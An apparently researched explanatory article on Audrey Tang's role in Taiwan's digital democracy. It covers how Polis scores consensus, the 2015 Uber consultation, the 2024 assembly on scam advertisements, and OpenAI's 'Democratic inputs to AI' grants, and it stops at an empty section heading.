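# Audrey Tang's influence on digital democracy and on pluralist AI alignment

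## Taiwan's Uber consultation and the Polis method

Audrey Tang is a Taiwanese programmer who served as the country's first digital minister and now urges governments and AI companies to give the public a say in how AI behaves. Tang came to politics through g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a community of volunteer programmers. Kao Chia-liang and other civic hackers founded it in 2012 because they were unhappy with the government's digital services, according to Plurality's *The Life of a Digital Democracy*, a chapter of the book Tang wrote with the economist Glen Weyl. In 2014, students and activists occupied government buildings for more than three weeks to stop a trade agreement with China. Tang helped build and run the communications network for these protesters, known as the Sunflower Movement, according to MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource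 its laws* (2018). Tang was digital minister from 2016 to 2024 and has been Taiwan's cyber ambassador-at-large since, according to the notes to RadicalxChange's podcast episode *Audrey Tang on Becoming a Good Enough Ancestor*.

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend and respect what they value. This definition doesn't specify whose intentions and values count. Pluralist alignment, which Tang defends, is the view that many communities should decide what good AI behaviour is, instead of one developer or one set of values. In *AI and Democracy* (2025), a University of Oxford podcast interview, Tang said that most societies do not want "a few people in Silicon Valley" to dictate how people relate to one another. But communities disagree, within themselves as much as with each other. Tang's answer to this problem draws on Taiwan's experience, especially a 2015 dispute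 about the ride-hailing company Uber.

The evidence that others acted on that experience because of Tang varies in strength. A recorded meeting between Tang and a company shows little more than that an idea could have been passed on. Adoption of a tool is stronger evidence, although Tang shares credit for Polis, the software central to the Uber consultation, with Colin Megill and colleagues, who built it in Seattle. The best evidence is a decision that someone made differently because of Tang's advice or the consultation, but it is also the rarest, because officials and companies seldom record what they would otherwise have done.

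### How Polis works

Polis collects short statements on a question. The convener, who sets up the conversation, writes the first few (the seed statements), and participants add their own, in at most 140 characters each. Participants see one statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass, but they cannot reply to each other. Polis' *Motivation* explains that its makers dropped threads and replies so that people could join at any point without feeling intimidated by what had gone before. Tang adds that trolls lose interest when they cannot reply.

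The votes form a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. If there are 100 statements, each participant is a point in a 100-dimensional space, which can't be plotted directly. Polis therefore uses principal component analysis, a standard technique, to find the two directions along which participants differ most, and uses them as the axes of a flat map. People who voted alike appear close together on the map.

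Next the software divides the map into opinion groups by k-means clustering. It places some number of centres, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its members and repeats. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) describes a fine pass with 100 clusters for the live picture and a coarse pass that tries two to five groups and picks the number that separates people best. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, points out that the range starts at two, so the software looks for a division even in a crowd that mostly agrees. Each update also starts from the previous grouping, so the final groups depend partly on the order in which votes came in.

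Polis then scores each statement for group-informed consensus. The formula, from The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, the documentation of the non-profit behind Polis, takes the number of people in a group who agree, A, and the number who voted, V, and multiplies the smoothed rates of all the groups:

$$\text{score} = \prod_{\text{groups}} \frac{A+1}{V+2}$$

The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted yet, and keep the software from dividing by zero. Take a conversation with one group of 90 people and another of 10, in which everybody votes on two statements:

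| Statement | Group of 90 | Group of 10 | Agreement overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 81 agree: 82/92 = 0.89 | 1 agrees: 2/12 = 0.17 | 82% | 0.15 |
| Y | 63 agree: 64/92 = 0.70 | 8 agree: 9/12 = 0.75 | 71% | 0.52 |

X comes first in a plain majority count, but Polis ranks Y well ahead because nine of the ten people in the small group did not agree with X. Even if everyone in the large group agreed with X, its score would rise only to 0.16.

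Scores are comparable only within one conversation. Three-quarters agreement in every group gives a score of about 0.56 with two groups and 0.24 with five. The Computational Democracy Project also warns that scores can vary a good deal depending on how the software divides participants into groups.

### Whether identical voters can swamp a minority

Tang called Polis "essentially clone proof" in a meeting with OpenAI staff, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' transcript, *Conversation with OpenAI*. Tang said that if ten thousand people joined and all voted the same way, they would merge into a single point on the map and could not make a minority group disappear.

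Participants who vote identically land on the same point of the map, but ten thousand of them still influence the map more than one person would. Principal component analysis uses every participant's row of votes, so ten thousand identical rows tilt the map towards whatever separates that group from everybody else, and differences among the rest may no longer be visible.

The score also depends on how many people vote each way within each group. If 900 newcomers join the group of 90 in the example above, all agreeing with X and disagreeing with Y, and the groups otherwise stay the same, X rises only from 0.15 to 0.16. Y falls from 0.52 to 0.05, so X now ranks first. Coordinated newcomers in the large group therefore cannot give their favourite a high score if the small group opposes it, but they can sharply lower the score of a statement that both groups liked. They can do more by voting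 like the small group on every other statement, so that they are placed in it. Ninety such newcomers who agree with X would raise it to 0.80. A convener can guard against this only by controlling who may log in.

Voting theorists also use "clones" to mean near-identical options on a ballot. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) say that researchers at Google DeepMind chose the voting rule for a system that drafts group statements because the rule is independent of such clones. They also compare Polis with other methods and credit only one method, which is not Polis, with a provable guarantee of fair representation.

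### The Uber consultation of 2015

vTaiwan, the process that made Polis famous, goes back to a g0v hackathon in December 2014. Jaclyn Tsai, a minister without portfolio, asked the volunteers there for a platform on which the entire nation could discuss policy, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects. They built a process with four stages: proposal, opinion, reflection and legislation. Tang was not yet in government. Cabinet ministers were looking for "reverse mentors" from civic technology at the time, and Tsai invited Tang and another g0v member to her office, as Tang recalls in an interview with the researcher Richard Haddock on archive.tw, a site of meeting transcripts.

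Uber suited the new process because taxi drivers wanted the company out and the ministries of transport, finance and economic affairs could not agree on what to do. An open question would probably have reproduced the quarrel over whether Uber was the sharing economy or mere exploitation of workers, so the organisers carefully prepared nine seed statements. Three were about the participants themselves, along the lines of "I have taken an Uber" or "I drive for a living". Three came from the ministries, with each minister choosing the sentence that best captured the ministry's position. For the last three, the organisers summarised the views of the taxi union, Uber and rural transport co-operatives (which were also running illegally) from their public posts and opinion pieces. Tang wanted people who felt outnumbered, as most of them did, to find at least one statement that sounded like them.

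More than 4,000 people took part over four weeks, according to g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page*. Within days the map showed two groups, and the one opposing Uber was about twice as large as the one supporting it. The first statements to win support from both groups were ones that hardly anybody could reject, such as that progress and the protection of workers and consumers both matter. Tang regards these statements as useful mainly because they show angry people that agreement is possible. Participants then wrote more specific statements about passenger safety and liability insurance, and reworded them to win votes from the other group.

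MIT Technology Review reported that seven statements had almost universal approval at the end. In them, participants called for a fair regulatory regime, the registration of private passenger vehicles, and drivers' freedom to work for several fleets and platforms at once. In Tang's later account on the Oxford podcast, the process took three weeks rather than four and produced nine ideas, each with over 85% agreement in every group. Tang said people accepted surge pricing but objected to fares below the taxi meter. The two accounts differ slightly in detail but agree in substance. The groups did not need to agree on whether Uber was good or bad for Taiwan, the question that had started the dispute.

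The Polis vote was one of four stages in vTaiwan, and its results set the agenda for a public meeting. Tang took the agreed statements into face-to-face talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts. At this stage of vTaiwan, the decision-makers talk on a live stream, with shared minutes and a chat that anyone can join, according to a description on Scrapbox, a note-sharing site. The government then adopted new regulations that broadly followed the consensus. *Conversation Networks* (Roy, Lessig and Tang, 2025) calls the facilitated conversations before and after a Polis vote "equally vital". The earlier ones produce good statements, and the later ones turn agreement into proposals that a ministry can use.

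The match between the agreed points and the regulations is decent evidence that the consultation influenced policy, and the independent reporting supports this. It is harder to say what the ministries would have done without it. Some of the agreed statements, such as the one about a fair regulatory regime, would fit almost any policy short of a ban. The 4,000 participants also chose to take part, so their consensus did not measure what Taiwan's 23 million people thought.

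Some papers give the wrong year for the Uber consultation. Gelauff dates it to 2018, the year its usual academic source appeared. *vTaiwan*, the preprint by Hsiao, Lin and colleagues, is that source. Tang is one of its five authors, so it is a participant's account as well as a study.

The consultation also affected the software. Polis's creators released its code under an open-source licence in 2016 in response to requests from the Taiwanese government, according to Participedia's *Polis*. The licence let anyone run or alter Polis without permission. The entry credits the government but does not name Tang.

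### How much depended on Taiwan

A common objection is that the process worked because of conditions particular to Taiwan. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of digital participation* attributes the country's success to a "unique blend of trust between citizens and government" and a lively, tech-savvy civil society.

Tang's account of the early years contradicts the part about trust. President Ma Ying-jeou's approval stood at 9% in 2014, and Tang told Haddock, "Anything with legitimacy above 9% met little resistance." Ministers expected to lose the next election and wanted to build ties with their successors, so both distrust and the prospect of defeat made the government more open to outsiders. Tang concedes that a government with 70% support has much less reason to let outsiders set its agenda. Tang thinks such methods add value when a problem is urgent or when nobody knows which authority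 is responsible for it, and Uber was a case of the second kind.

Tang told OpenAI that partisanship was the hardest obstacle, because if one large party adopted a method, the other would pick a different one to show its independence. The organisers therefore first developed vTaiwan in places with no party affiliation, at a g0v hackathon in the national academy and at National Taiwan University. Tang advised OpenAI to similarly let an outside body run any consultation.

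Pre-commitment is a promise, made before a consultation, to answer or act on whatever comes out of it. As a minister with no budget, Tang promised to spend four or seven hours on site, even on a remote island, answering the top statements point by point, without knowing what they would be. Tang thinks a convener who breaks such a promise is worse off than before, because participants conclude that the consultation was a survey for show.

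Tang also set up a network of participation officers, civil servants in every ministry whose job is to deal with the public. For three years before the pandemic, the network took up two cases a month. The officers chose one by vote from citizens' petitions, and ministers nominated the other. The network gave career officials a reason to continue the work when ministers changed.

However, Tang joined the cabinet only in 2016, so neither Tang's pre-commitments as minister nor the participation officers can explain the Uber result. In 2015, vTaiwan had a weak government, a willing minister in Jaclyn Tsai, a neutral host and a dispute that the ministries could not settle. Other countries can arrange a neutral host and, with luck, a willing minister, but they cannot arrange a weak government or a deadlocked dispute.

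Whether these methods work in large populations is also a fair concern. Tang said on the Oxford podcast that such tools had previously worked only in places with ten million people or fewer, because listening across a large and varied population takes so many mediators and translators. Taiwan, with 23 million people, was already an exception, and it has cheap broadband even in its mountains. Tang now cites California and Japan as larger places that have adopted the methods with the help of language models.

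Tang's argument that approval ratings show the method's effect deserves less weight than it tends to get. On the podcast, Tang said that the government held more than 100 collaborative meetings over six years while approval went from 9% to over 70% by 2020. But the 9% was Ma's rating, and the figure of over 70% was for a different president, Tsai Ing-wen, in the first year of the pandemic. Tang told Haddock that Tsai's approval had dipped to around 30% in between, while the participation officers were hard at work.

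### What became of vTaiwan

The government was never required to act on vTaiwan's results. Jason Hsu, a former activist and opposition legislator who had helped start it, called it "a tiger without teeth". In 2016 about 450 citizens used it to break a four-year deadlock over online alcohol sales, and the government put their proposals into a draft bill within weeks. Tsai's new administration then withdrew all pending bills, and that one was never reintroduced. Karen Yu, a legislator from Tsai's party, said in 2018 that vTaiwan was "not a huge priority" and had at times come "close to death".

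Beth Noveck, who directed the Governance Lab at New York University, had long promoted vTaiwan as a model, but she was pessimistic about it in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* She quotes Hsu as saying that nobody had used the platform for a major decision since 2018 and that legislators did not take it seriously. She did not think Taiwan was unusual. Madrid's online platform drew almost half a million sign-ups and 28,000 proposals from residents, one of which became policy.

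The figures people quote for vTaiwan's success have not changed for years, and one of them, a count of topics discussed, is now quoted as a count of laws. By February 2018, on g0v's count, vTaiwan had discussed 26 cases, and 80% of them, about 21, had led to "decisive government action". In a 2020 conversation on archive.tw, a colleague of Noveck's asked Tang whether the figure of "26 pieces of legislation" was still current. Tang replied that the number had not changed, that parliament had since passed a few of the drafts, and that a case on e-scooters had produced agreement but no regulation yet. Yang and Bachmann still wrote of 26 pieces of legislation in 2025. Tang gave OpenAI a lower figure of half a dozen laws, plus regulations.

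Yang and Bachmann report that vTaiwan held a consultation on AI regulation in December 2024, partly to gather input for a proposed basic law. On Polis, 104 people voted, and 44 attended the workshop in Taipei, compared with more than 4,000 participants in the Uber case. One event on a drier subject does not establish a decline, and Yang and Bachmann, who helped design the workshop, do not present it as one. After the discussion, 53% changed their answer on whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data. The group's views ended up closer together and slightly more opposed to disclosure.

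People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* describes most participants as 20 to 40 years old, with more education and digital skill than average. The government has withdrawn its direct support, and volunteers now run the process alone, according to a passage from People Powered in Scrapbox's *vTaiwanは2025年現在は政府支援を受けていない* (2025).

Tang replies that vTaiwan was a pilot, run outside the government so that reformers inside could adopt whatever worked. New Public's *How Taiwan is leading the way in digital democracy* likewise calls it a deliberately experimental platform for committed participants. On this view, its successor is Join, the government's own petition site. Tang has described Join as much the same process, with senior civil servants in place of the g0v volunteers. Join had nearly five million users by 2018, when vTaiwan had reached 200,000 people,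 and Tang told Haddock that individual petitions on Join have since drawn hundreds of thousands of signatures.

The reply is a reasonably accurate account of where the method went, but it gives weaker support to the claim that the public makes law this way. When a petition on Join passes 5,000 signatures, an agency that has agreed to take part must answer it point by point, but it may still refuse the proposal if it explains why.

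## The 2024 assembly on scam advertisements and the use of Polis by other governments

Tang's later case for public control of technology rests on an online assembly held in March 2024, a few months before Taiwan passed a law with heavy fines for social media platforms. That month Tang opened Facebook and saw an AI-generated scam in which Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, appeared to offer investment advice in Mandarin. Tang recalls in AI Frontiers' *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025) that many such scams were costing people in Taiwan a great deal of money. Tang thought it unacceptable for the government to regulate content, so the digital ministry asked citizens what to do. It called the exercise an alignment assembly, a name for public consultations on how AI should behave or be governed.

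### From 200,000 text messages to 44 tables

The Ministry of Digital Affairs used 111, the government's official messaging number, to text 200,000 random phone numbers. It received 1,760 valid replies, a response rate below 1%, according to its *“Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity” Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*. The organisers picked people from among the respondents to match the population by gender, age and region. On 23 March, 447 of them met online for an afternoon at 44 tables of about ten people. People who work in the digital industry filled 12 of the tables.

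Researchers at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University ran the assembly on a platform from Stanford University, not on Polis. They used deliberative polling, in which the same people answer a survey before and after they discuss a subject. Participants watched two short videos and had a handbook with arguments for and against each option. Each table then chose two questions for a panel of experts, according to Liu's *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (2024).

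Tang has compared the AI facilitator at each table to "an enhanced chess clock with manners". It showed transcripts, summarised the discussion, reminded quiet people to speak and limited interruptions to five seconds. According to Tang, participants had to convince the nine others at their table before an idea could advance, which filtered out the most drastic proposals.

The ministry's report contains no such rule. The organisers wrote the policy options in advance, and the published results are the percentages of individuals who supported each option. Participants may well have looked for agreement at their tables, but these figures don't show which ideas they agreed on. The official topic, how large platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity", was also broader than scams, and none of the survey questions in the report mentions advertisements.

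| Proposal | Support after discussion | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Users must label or watermark AI-generated content | 89.7% | −2.5 |
| The government should impose substantial fines on platforms that harm information integrity by misusing AI | 85.5% | −4.4 |
| The government should suspend AI systems that violate the standards until someone has reviewed and corrected them | 83.5% | −6.9 |
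| Platforms must disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 55.6% | −27.5 |

Most proposals started with very high support and lost some of it during discussion. Support for disclosing algorithms fell the most, and participants in the smaller vTaiwan consultation on AI that December also became slightly less supportive of it. The assembly did not settle its first question, whether to rely on platforms to regulate themselves or on the government to supervise them. About 85% of participants said that platforms should bear the primary responsibility and 86% said that the government should, so at least 71% must have agreed with both.

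Tang writes that the participants mirrored Taiwan's population by age, region, education and occupation. But 88% had at least a college degree, and 93% needed a computer or the internet for work, compared with about 54% of Taiwanese employees.

### What the assembly added to the law

The cabinet approved a package of anti-fraud bills on 9 May 2024, less than seven weeks after the assembly, and the legislature passed the main one, the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, on 12 July. The act requires large advertising platforms to keep fraudulent content off their services, remove it when they learn of it and tell the police who bought and financed it, according to Chung's *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading* (2024). The cabinet's package also required foreign platforms to appoint a legal representative in Taiwan. Those that failed to do so, or ignored an order to remove an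 advertisement, would face fines of NT$2.5 million to NT$25 million (about US$77,000 to US$770,000), as Chin reported in *Cabinet approves bills targeting scams*.

Tang says the new laws had "unanimous parliamentary support", but Chung's report gives no vote count. The cabinet later said in *全民反詐打擊詐騙 共築信任社會* (Executive Yuan, 2024) that all party caucuses had shown "high support", and the justice ministry thanked every legislator for backing the package. Support clearly crossed party lines, although neither statement records a unanimous vote. The legislature did vote unanimously in May 2023, ten months before the assembly, to make deepfake fraud punishable by up to seven years in prison, according to the Taipei Times (2023).

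The government was already tightening the rules for platforms. A 2023 law required them to verify anyone who advertised financial products, according to a Reuters investigation that Carrier Management (2025) republished. Ministries other than the digital ministry did most of the work on the 2024 package. The cabinet had put the interior ministry in charge, and the Ministry of Justice's *打詐四法三讀，展開打詐新篇章* (2024) says that the justice ministry drafted the bills. Legislators complained that the digital ministry had "no presence" in the fight against fraud. They counted 10 mentions of it in the government's anti-fraud plan and 127 of the interior ministry, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *針對堵詐、阻詐成效（第二季）書面報告* (2024).

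The assembly may still have reassured ministers that the public would accept strict duties for platforms, which was useful to know in a country proud of its free internet. After hearing the arguments, 85.5% of participants wanted substantial fines. But almost 90% had wanted them beforehand, so ministers could have learned much the same from an ordinary opinion poll. In its report, the ministry claims less than Tang does, presenting the cabinet's draft as in line with public expectations, not as a product of the assembly. It does describe one direct follow-up, a meeting on 17 April at which international technology companies discussed the citizens' concerns and responded positively to the idea of submitting their language models to Taiwan's AI evaluation centre.

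### Whether the advertisements disappeared

Scam advertisements fell sharply but were still plentiful in 2025, although Tang writes, "By 2025, the scam ads were gone." The digital ministry told Reuters that advertisements for investment scams had fallen by 96% and those impersonating someone by 94%. Facebook removed more than 38,000 scam advertisements in the first quarter of 2025, according to police figures in Taiwan News. That summer, Taipei's city government notified Meta, Facebook's owner, of 1,763 infractions in less than a month, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. Taiwan fined Meta four times in 2025, for a total of about $590,000.

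Meta removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, according to a September 2026 statement by the Ministry of Digital Affairs. Removals can rise because a platform is looking harder, so this number isn't evidence that scams increased. In Meta's internal tests in Taiwan and Singapore, which has a similar rule, verifying advertisers cut scam advertisements immediately by up to 29%. The ministry describes a larger effect from the law, but its figures cover particular kinds of scam over a longer period, and it also credits its own AI scanning and a public reporting site. Police recorded 43% fewer telecom and online fraud cases overall in July 2026 than in August 2024, and losses fell by 71%, according to the technology site KOCPC.

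Internal Meta documents obtained by Reuters suggest that the threat of fines did the most to change the company's behaviour. Regulators first asked Meta to verify financial advertisers. Meta asked for more time but did not satisfy the regulators, who then demanded that it verify all advertisers or pay $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's profit in Taiwan, and Meta complied before the deadline.

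Some of the harm moved abroad, because when Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same advertisements more often to people in other countries. The company recovered much of the lost revenue this way, and according to one internal document, the harm was redistributed along with the money. This is a problem for any plan to let each community steer a global platform, because an assembly that mirrors one country can't represent the people elsewhere who then see the scams.

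### What other governments adopted

On 9 May 2024, the day the cabinet approved the bills, Tang's ministry met the British government's Policy Lab, which wanted to learn about Taiwan's approach. A ministry official told the visitors about the March assembly, according to archive.tw's *Conversation with UK Policy Lab and TPX* (2024). Gelauff found that Britain's Department for Education had its own branded version of Polis in 2025 and 2026. The meeting is weak evidence that Taiwan influenced the department's choice of software, because British organisations had used Polis by 2020 and the meeting was with Policy Lab, not the department.

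Most of the adoption Gelauff documents is of the Polis software. Slovakia's DEMDIS runs its own copy and convened 31 of the 271 conversations in the full collection, more than any other convener. In the Netherlands, PolisNL has published ten conversations with 118 to 1,213 participants each. Finland has a national platform, Voxit, which began as a version of Polis and has since replaced the part that computes opinion groups. A state office in Hawaii used a version of Polis for a project on economic recovery in 2025. Adopting the software does not commit a government to answering the public, and Gelauff's data do not show whether any of these governments promised to.

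Austria combined Polis with a mini-public, a small body of citizens that deliberates on behalf of the population. Its national climate assembly met over six weekends in 2022, with input from five parallel Polis conversations that had more than 5,000 participants in total. The assembly's members were there to consider this input, so the participants had a definite audience, but this was a weaker arrangement than Tang's pre-commitments as minister. Taiwan's example may have encouraged Austria to use the software, but there is no documented link to Tang.

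Tang has openly advocated for listening tools like Polis in the United States. In *AI to Amplify Civic Participation* (Tang, 2026), published in November, Tang urged New York City to adopt its own version. The city's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had set up an Office of Mass Engagement in January and asked people to judge it by "whether engagement changes outcomes". Tang objected that the office had mainly rallied residents behind the mayor's own priorities. New York had publicly promised residents influence before it had a method for listening to them.

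Tang offered Engaged California, which the state's Office of Data and Innovation runs, as a model. In the project Tang described, government workers discussed how to make their organisations more efficient. This is a sensible use of the method, because state employees know where the waste is and their employer can act on their proposals. Tang's praise for the project does not show that Tang brought it about.

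### What happens when a conversation grows

Polis can handle very large numbers of people. Aufstehen, a left-wing movement in Germany, used it in 2018 to ask early supporters what it should stand for, and more than 33,000 of them cast over two million votes. That turnout was unusual, as the median number of participants in the 119 conversations that Gelauff analysed was 332. The typical first visit lasted about four minutes, and only 8.5% of participants could be shown to have come back for a second.

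Gelauff distinguishes short conversations, in which people can vote on nearly every statement, from open-ended ones, in which new statements keep arriving. The median participant voted on 93% of the available statements in the short conversations but on 15% in the open-ended ones. This gap comes mainly from the number of statements, since participants in the short conversations spent the same time on their first visit and cast only slightly more votes (33 instead of 27).

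This affects the opinion groups, which are only reliable if people have voted on many of the same statements. The median open-ended conversation has 208 statements. If two people each vote on a random 15% of them, they have only about five in common. In a short conversation with 85 statements and 93% completion, they would share more than 70. Polis doesn't choose statements purely at random, so the real overlap will differ, but grouping people in a large open conversation clearly requires much more inference because they have far fewer statements in common.

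Gelauff also estimates that with 10% more statements, each participant casts only about 2% more votes. At that rate, if the number of statements doubled, each participant would cast about 14% more votes, but the share of statements they voted on would fall by more than 40%.

The number of opinion groups is not very stable either. Gelauff recomputed the groups in 112 conversations from the final votes alone, without the previous groupings that Polis normally starts from. The number changed in 42 of them, usually upwards. Gelauff does not claim that the new numbers are more correct. But when a government announces that its public is split into two camps, that number may be an artifact of the order in which people voted.

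Conveners have a great deal of control over what participants see. They wrote a median of 23 seed statements before opening a conversation, and in 61% of conversations they added more later. They also rejected about 45% of the roughly 37,000 statements that participants submitted, and Polis does not tell people whether the convener accepted theirs. The median conversation had a lower rejection rate, 14% for short conversations and 30% for open-ended ones, which suggests that conveners rejected a larger share where more statements came in. Some of the rejected statements were surely duplicates or spam, but conveners seem to exercise more discretion when more people take part.

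When Polis chooses which statements to show participants, it gives priority to those that people agree with. Among equally divisive statements with ten votes each, one that everybody supported gets 121 times the priority of one that everybody rejected. A bug disabled this preference between March 2025 and July 2026. In Gelauff's data, 82% of statements drew more agreement than disagreement, but it isn't clear how much of that reflects public opinion rather than the way Polis prioritises statements.

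### Mini-publics, AI facilitators and AI stand-ins

One answer to the scaling problem is to ask fewer people for more of their time. Taiwan's 447 participants spent an afternoon instead of four minutes, and the AI facilitator made it possible to run 44 tables at once. Conventional citizens' assemblies often have room for only 100 to 200 people and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026). Participants in Taiwan rated the equality of discussion at their tables 8.1 out of 10, but the coverage of important points only 7.0.

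There is also evidence that such discussions change minds. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, a partner in Taiwan's assembly, had hundreds of people discuss contentious issues for 12 hours on an AI-assisted platform and compared them with a control group. Johnson's *Can Deliberation Revitalize Democracy* reports that participants changed their opinions and moved towards consensus across party lines. The control group makes this better evidence than Taiwan's before-and-after survey. However, neither design compares AI facilitators with human ones, and good facilitation cannot make a sample representative when 88% of its members have been to college.

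A mini-public also makes decisions that people outside it have to live with. Fulay and colleagues tested whether AI could help people accept decisions they had voted against. In their experiment with 181 people, some gave a 45-minute interview to an AI about their lives and views on employment policy. Some explored a map of other people's positions, with recordings of the experiences behind them. Those who used the map trusted the process more and found it more legitimate, even though the decisions went against their preferences. They did not become consistently more willing to engage with people who disagreed with them. The participants were paid online workers and nobody was going to carry out the decisions, so an unfavorable result had little effect on them.

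The most ambitious proposal is to have AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), an agent interviews a person and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. The researchers tested three ways for 746 Americans to help divide a budget among AI safety priorities. Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an agent represented them, and 6.1 when a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. They also revised their preferences more when they joined the discussion themselves.

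These results are fairly encouraging for agents as a supplement, but the comparison was easier than it sounds because people who joined the discussion themselves talked to four AI agents rather than other citizens. Participants split evenly when the researchers asked them to compare being represented by an agent with a discussion among humans.

Agents also bring a new kind of inequality. In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, an agent pulled the final budget closer to its client's wishes if the client had told it to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents that spoke later or ran on one company's model also had more influence. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input, not replace it. Of their participants, 80% were at least moderately worried that people would manipulate such a system.

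## Public input at OpenAI and Anthropic

In the spring of 2023, Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, described to Tang an idea that resembles these agents. He imagined a million people in one discussion, with AI models summarising what each person said and relaying it to others, though he thought it might be "entirely unrealistic". More immediately, OpenAI was considering whether a broad group of people could settle some of its policy questions. Zaremba and his colleague Arka Dhar wanted to know where Polis and similar systems work and where they fail. The Ministry of Digital Affairs published the transcript without a date, but the call was probably in April or May, because Tang mentions that year's Summit for Democracy, held at the end of March, and assemblies planned for June.

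### Tang's advice to OpenAI

When Zaremba asked for cases in which the process had and hadn't worked, Tang replied, "This process always works," and said that only its legitimacy varies. This reply is not very informative, because Polis will produce a ranking of statements however bitterly people disagree. Tang was more helpful on how opponents undermine a consultation. Some argue that the public should not decide the question. Taiwanese campaigners against the death penalty, for example, say the constitutional court should decide the issue. Others refuse to take part because they distrust the host.

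Zaremba concluded that outsiders should run the difficult cases, even on a system that OpenAI had built. Tang agreed and suggested Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products. Consumer Reports could invite Google DeepMind and Anthropic to join on the same terms, and OpenAI could be the first to commit in advance to responding to the results. For instance, OpenAI could promise to respond to the ten statements with the highest group-informed consensus, or to every statement with more than 85% agreement.

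Dhar wanted participants who represented humanity rather than just early adopters, since AI may affect people who never use it. Tang recommended choosing them by lottery. The organisers could draw a hundred times more people than they needed and replace anyone who declined with someone in a similar situation. Everyone else could help set the agenda online, and the participants would then work out a consensus.

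Dhar had already tried Polis inside OpenAI and found that employees wrote better statements than the paid outsiders he had included. Tang said the quality of the statements mattered only for some purposes. A government that wants to stop taxi drivers from blocking the streets needs all of them on the platform, however well they write. For better statements, Tang suggested inviting people who had used ChatGPT for a while and offering them a chance to win a free upgrade. But this would have recruited existing users, and Dhar did not want to rely on them.

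### Ten grants, and who inspired them

On 25 May 2023, OpenAI's non-profit parent offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in how the public could decide "what rules AI systems should follow". According to *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), each team had to involve at least 500 participants and publish its code and findings. Teams could write their own questions or choose from a list, which included whether AI assistants should give medical advice and how they should discuss the views of public figures. OpenAI limited the programme to model behaviour because the company could test rules for behaviour by comparing versions of a model. It said it cared more about improving the methods than about the answers, and that the results were not binding, "at least for now".

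OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries, according to its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), and a committee of employees and outside experts picked the winners, including a vTaiwan team. The team's report, *Recursive Public*, says that AI governance is a question of power as well as technology, and that future deliberations must be clearly connected to outcomes that matter to participants.

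The teams also found practical problems. People recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI, and many teams saw opinions change from day to day. One team, Collective Dialogues, produced guidelines, even on vaccine information, that more than 72% of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported. But every session included a few people who thought it wrong to restrict an assistant's answers at all, and the majority outvoted them. Group-informed consensus would protect such people only if the software put them in a group of their own.

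Tang claims some credit for the programme. In *Meeting with OpenAI*, an October 2023 transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang told James Hairston, OpenAI's head of international policy, that the talk with Zaremba "did eventually lead to" the announcement. Tang had invited Hairston to edit the transcript before publication, and the claim stayed in, but this is weak corroboration because Hairston had been at OpenAI for only about five months and was not one of the announcement's authors.

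Zaremba and Dhar are the first two authors listed. Dhar had called the conversation with Tang "a fantastic kickoff for us". OpenAI thanked Colin Megill of Polis and Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that organises public input on AI, but not Tang. It listed Polis among its inspirations, along with RadicalxChange, Wikipedia and others, but not vTaiwan. *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'*, Billy Perrigo's account for TIME, begins in early May 2023, when Megill met with seven OpenAI employees and Zaremba asked for his help.

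Zaremba had also been reading about deliberative democracy for several years, so Tang probably encouraged an interest OpenAI already had. Tang may also have influenced the design, but OpenAI would probably have tried something similar anyway. Much of Taiwan's influence reached OpenAI through Polis, whose makers OpenAI could consult directly.

OpenAI did not adopt Tang's view of what to measure. Tang told Hairston that the smallest unit of an alignment assembly should be a community, because adding up individual preferences loses what people work out together. A few weeks later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Perrigo that AI "can just chat with everybody and get their actual preferences". Altman's version would be much easier to scale, but it has no step in which people rewrite their statements to win over the other side, as they did in the Uber consultation.

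Tang's more concrete request, for help with Taiwan's languages, also made little progress that year. In the spring, Tang said GPT-4 handled only one of Taiwan's 20 national languages, so using it in consultations would worsen the bias towards Mandarin. Dhar offered to help. By October, Tang was telling Hairston that OpenAI's models produced Cantonese but identified it as Taiwanese, and asking why a similar project with Iceland had produced so few visible results. Hairston said OpenAI was still looking for the most efficient way to do such work.

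In June 2023, OpenAI also worked with the Collective Intelligence Project on an alignment assembly. A sample of 1,000 Americans ranked the risks of language models that concerned them most, and some then discussed the results online. In *Alignment Assemblies*, the Collective Intelligence Project promised that the list would inform model evaluations and the criteria for releasing models. Because a ranked list can inform almost any decision, it is difficult to tell whether this one changed any. Tang later urged OpenAI to make sure its work on democratic input was "not just a consultation" but gave communities something they could use.

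### Collective Constitutional AI

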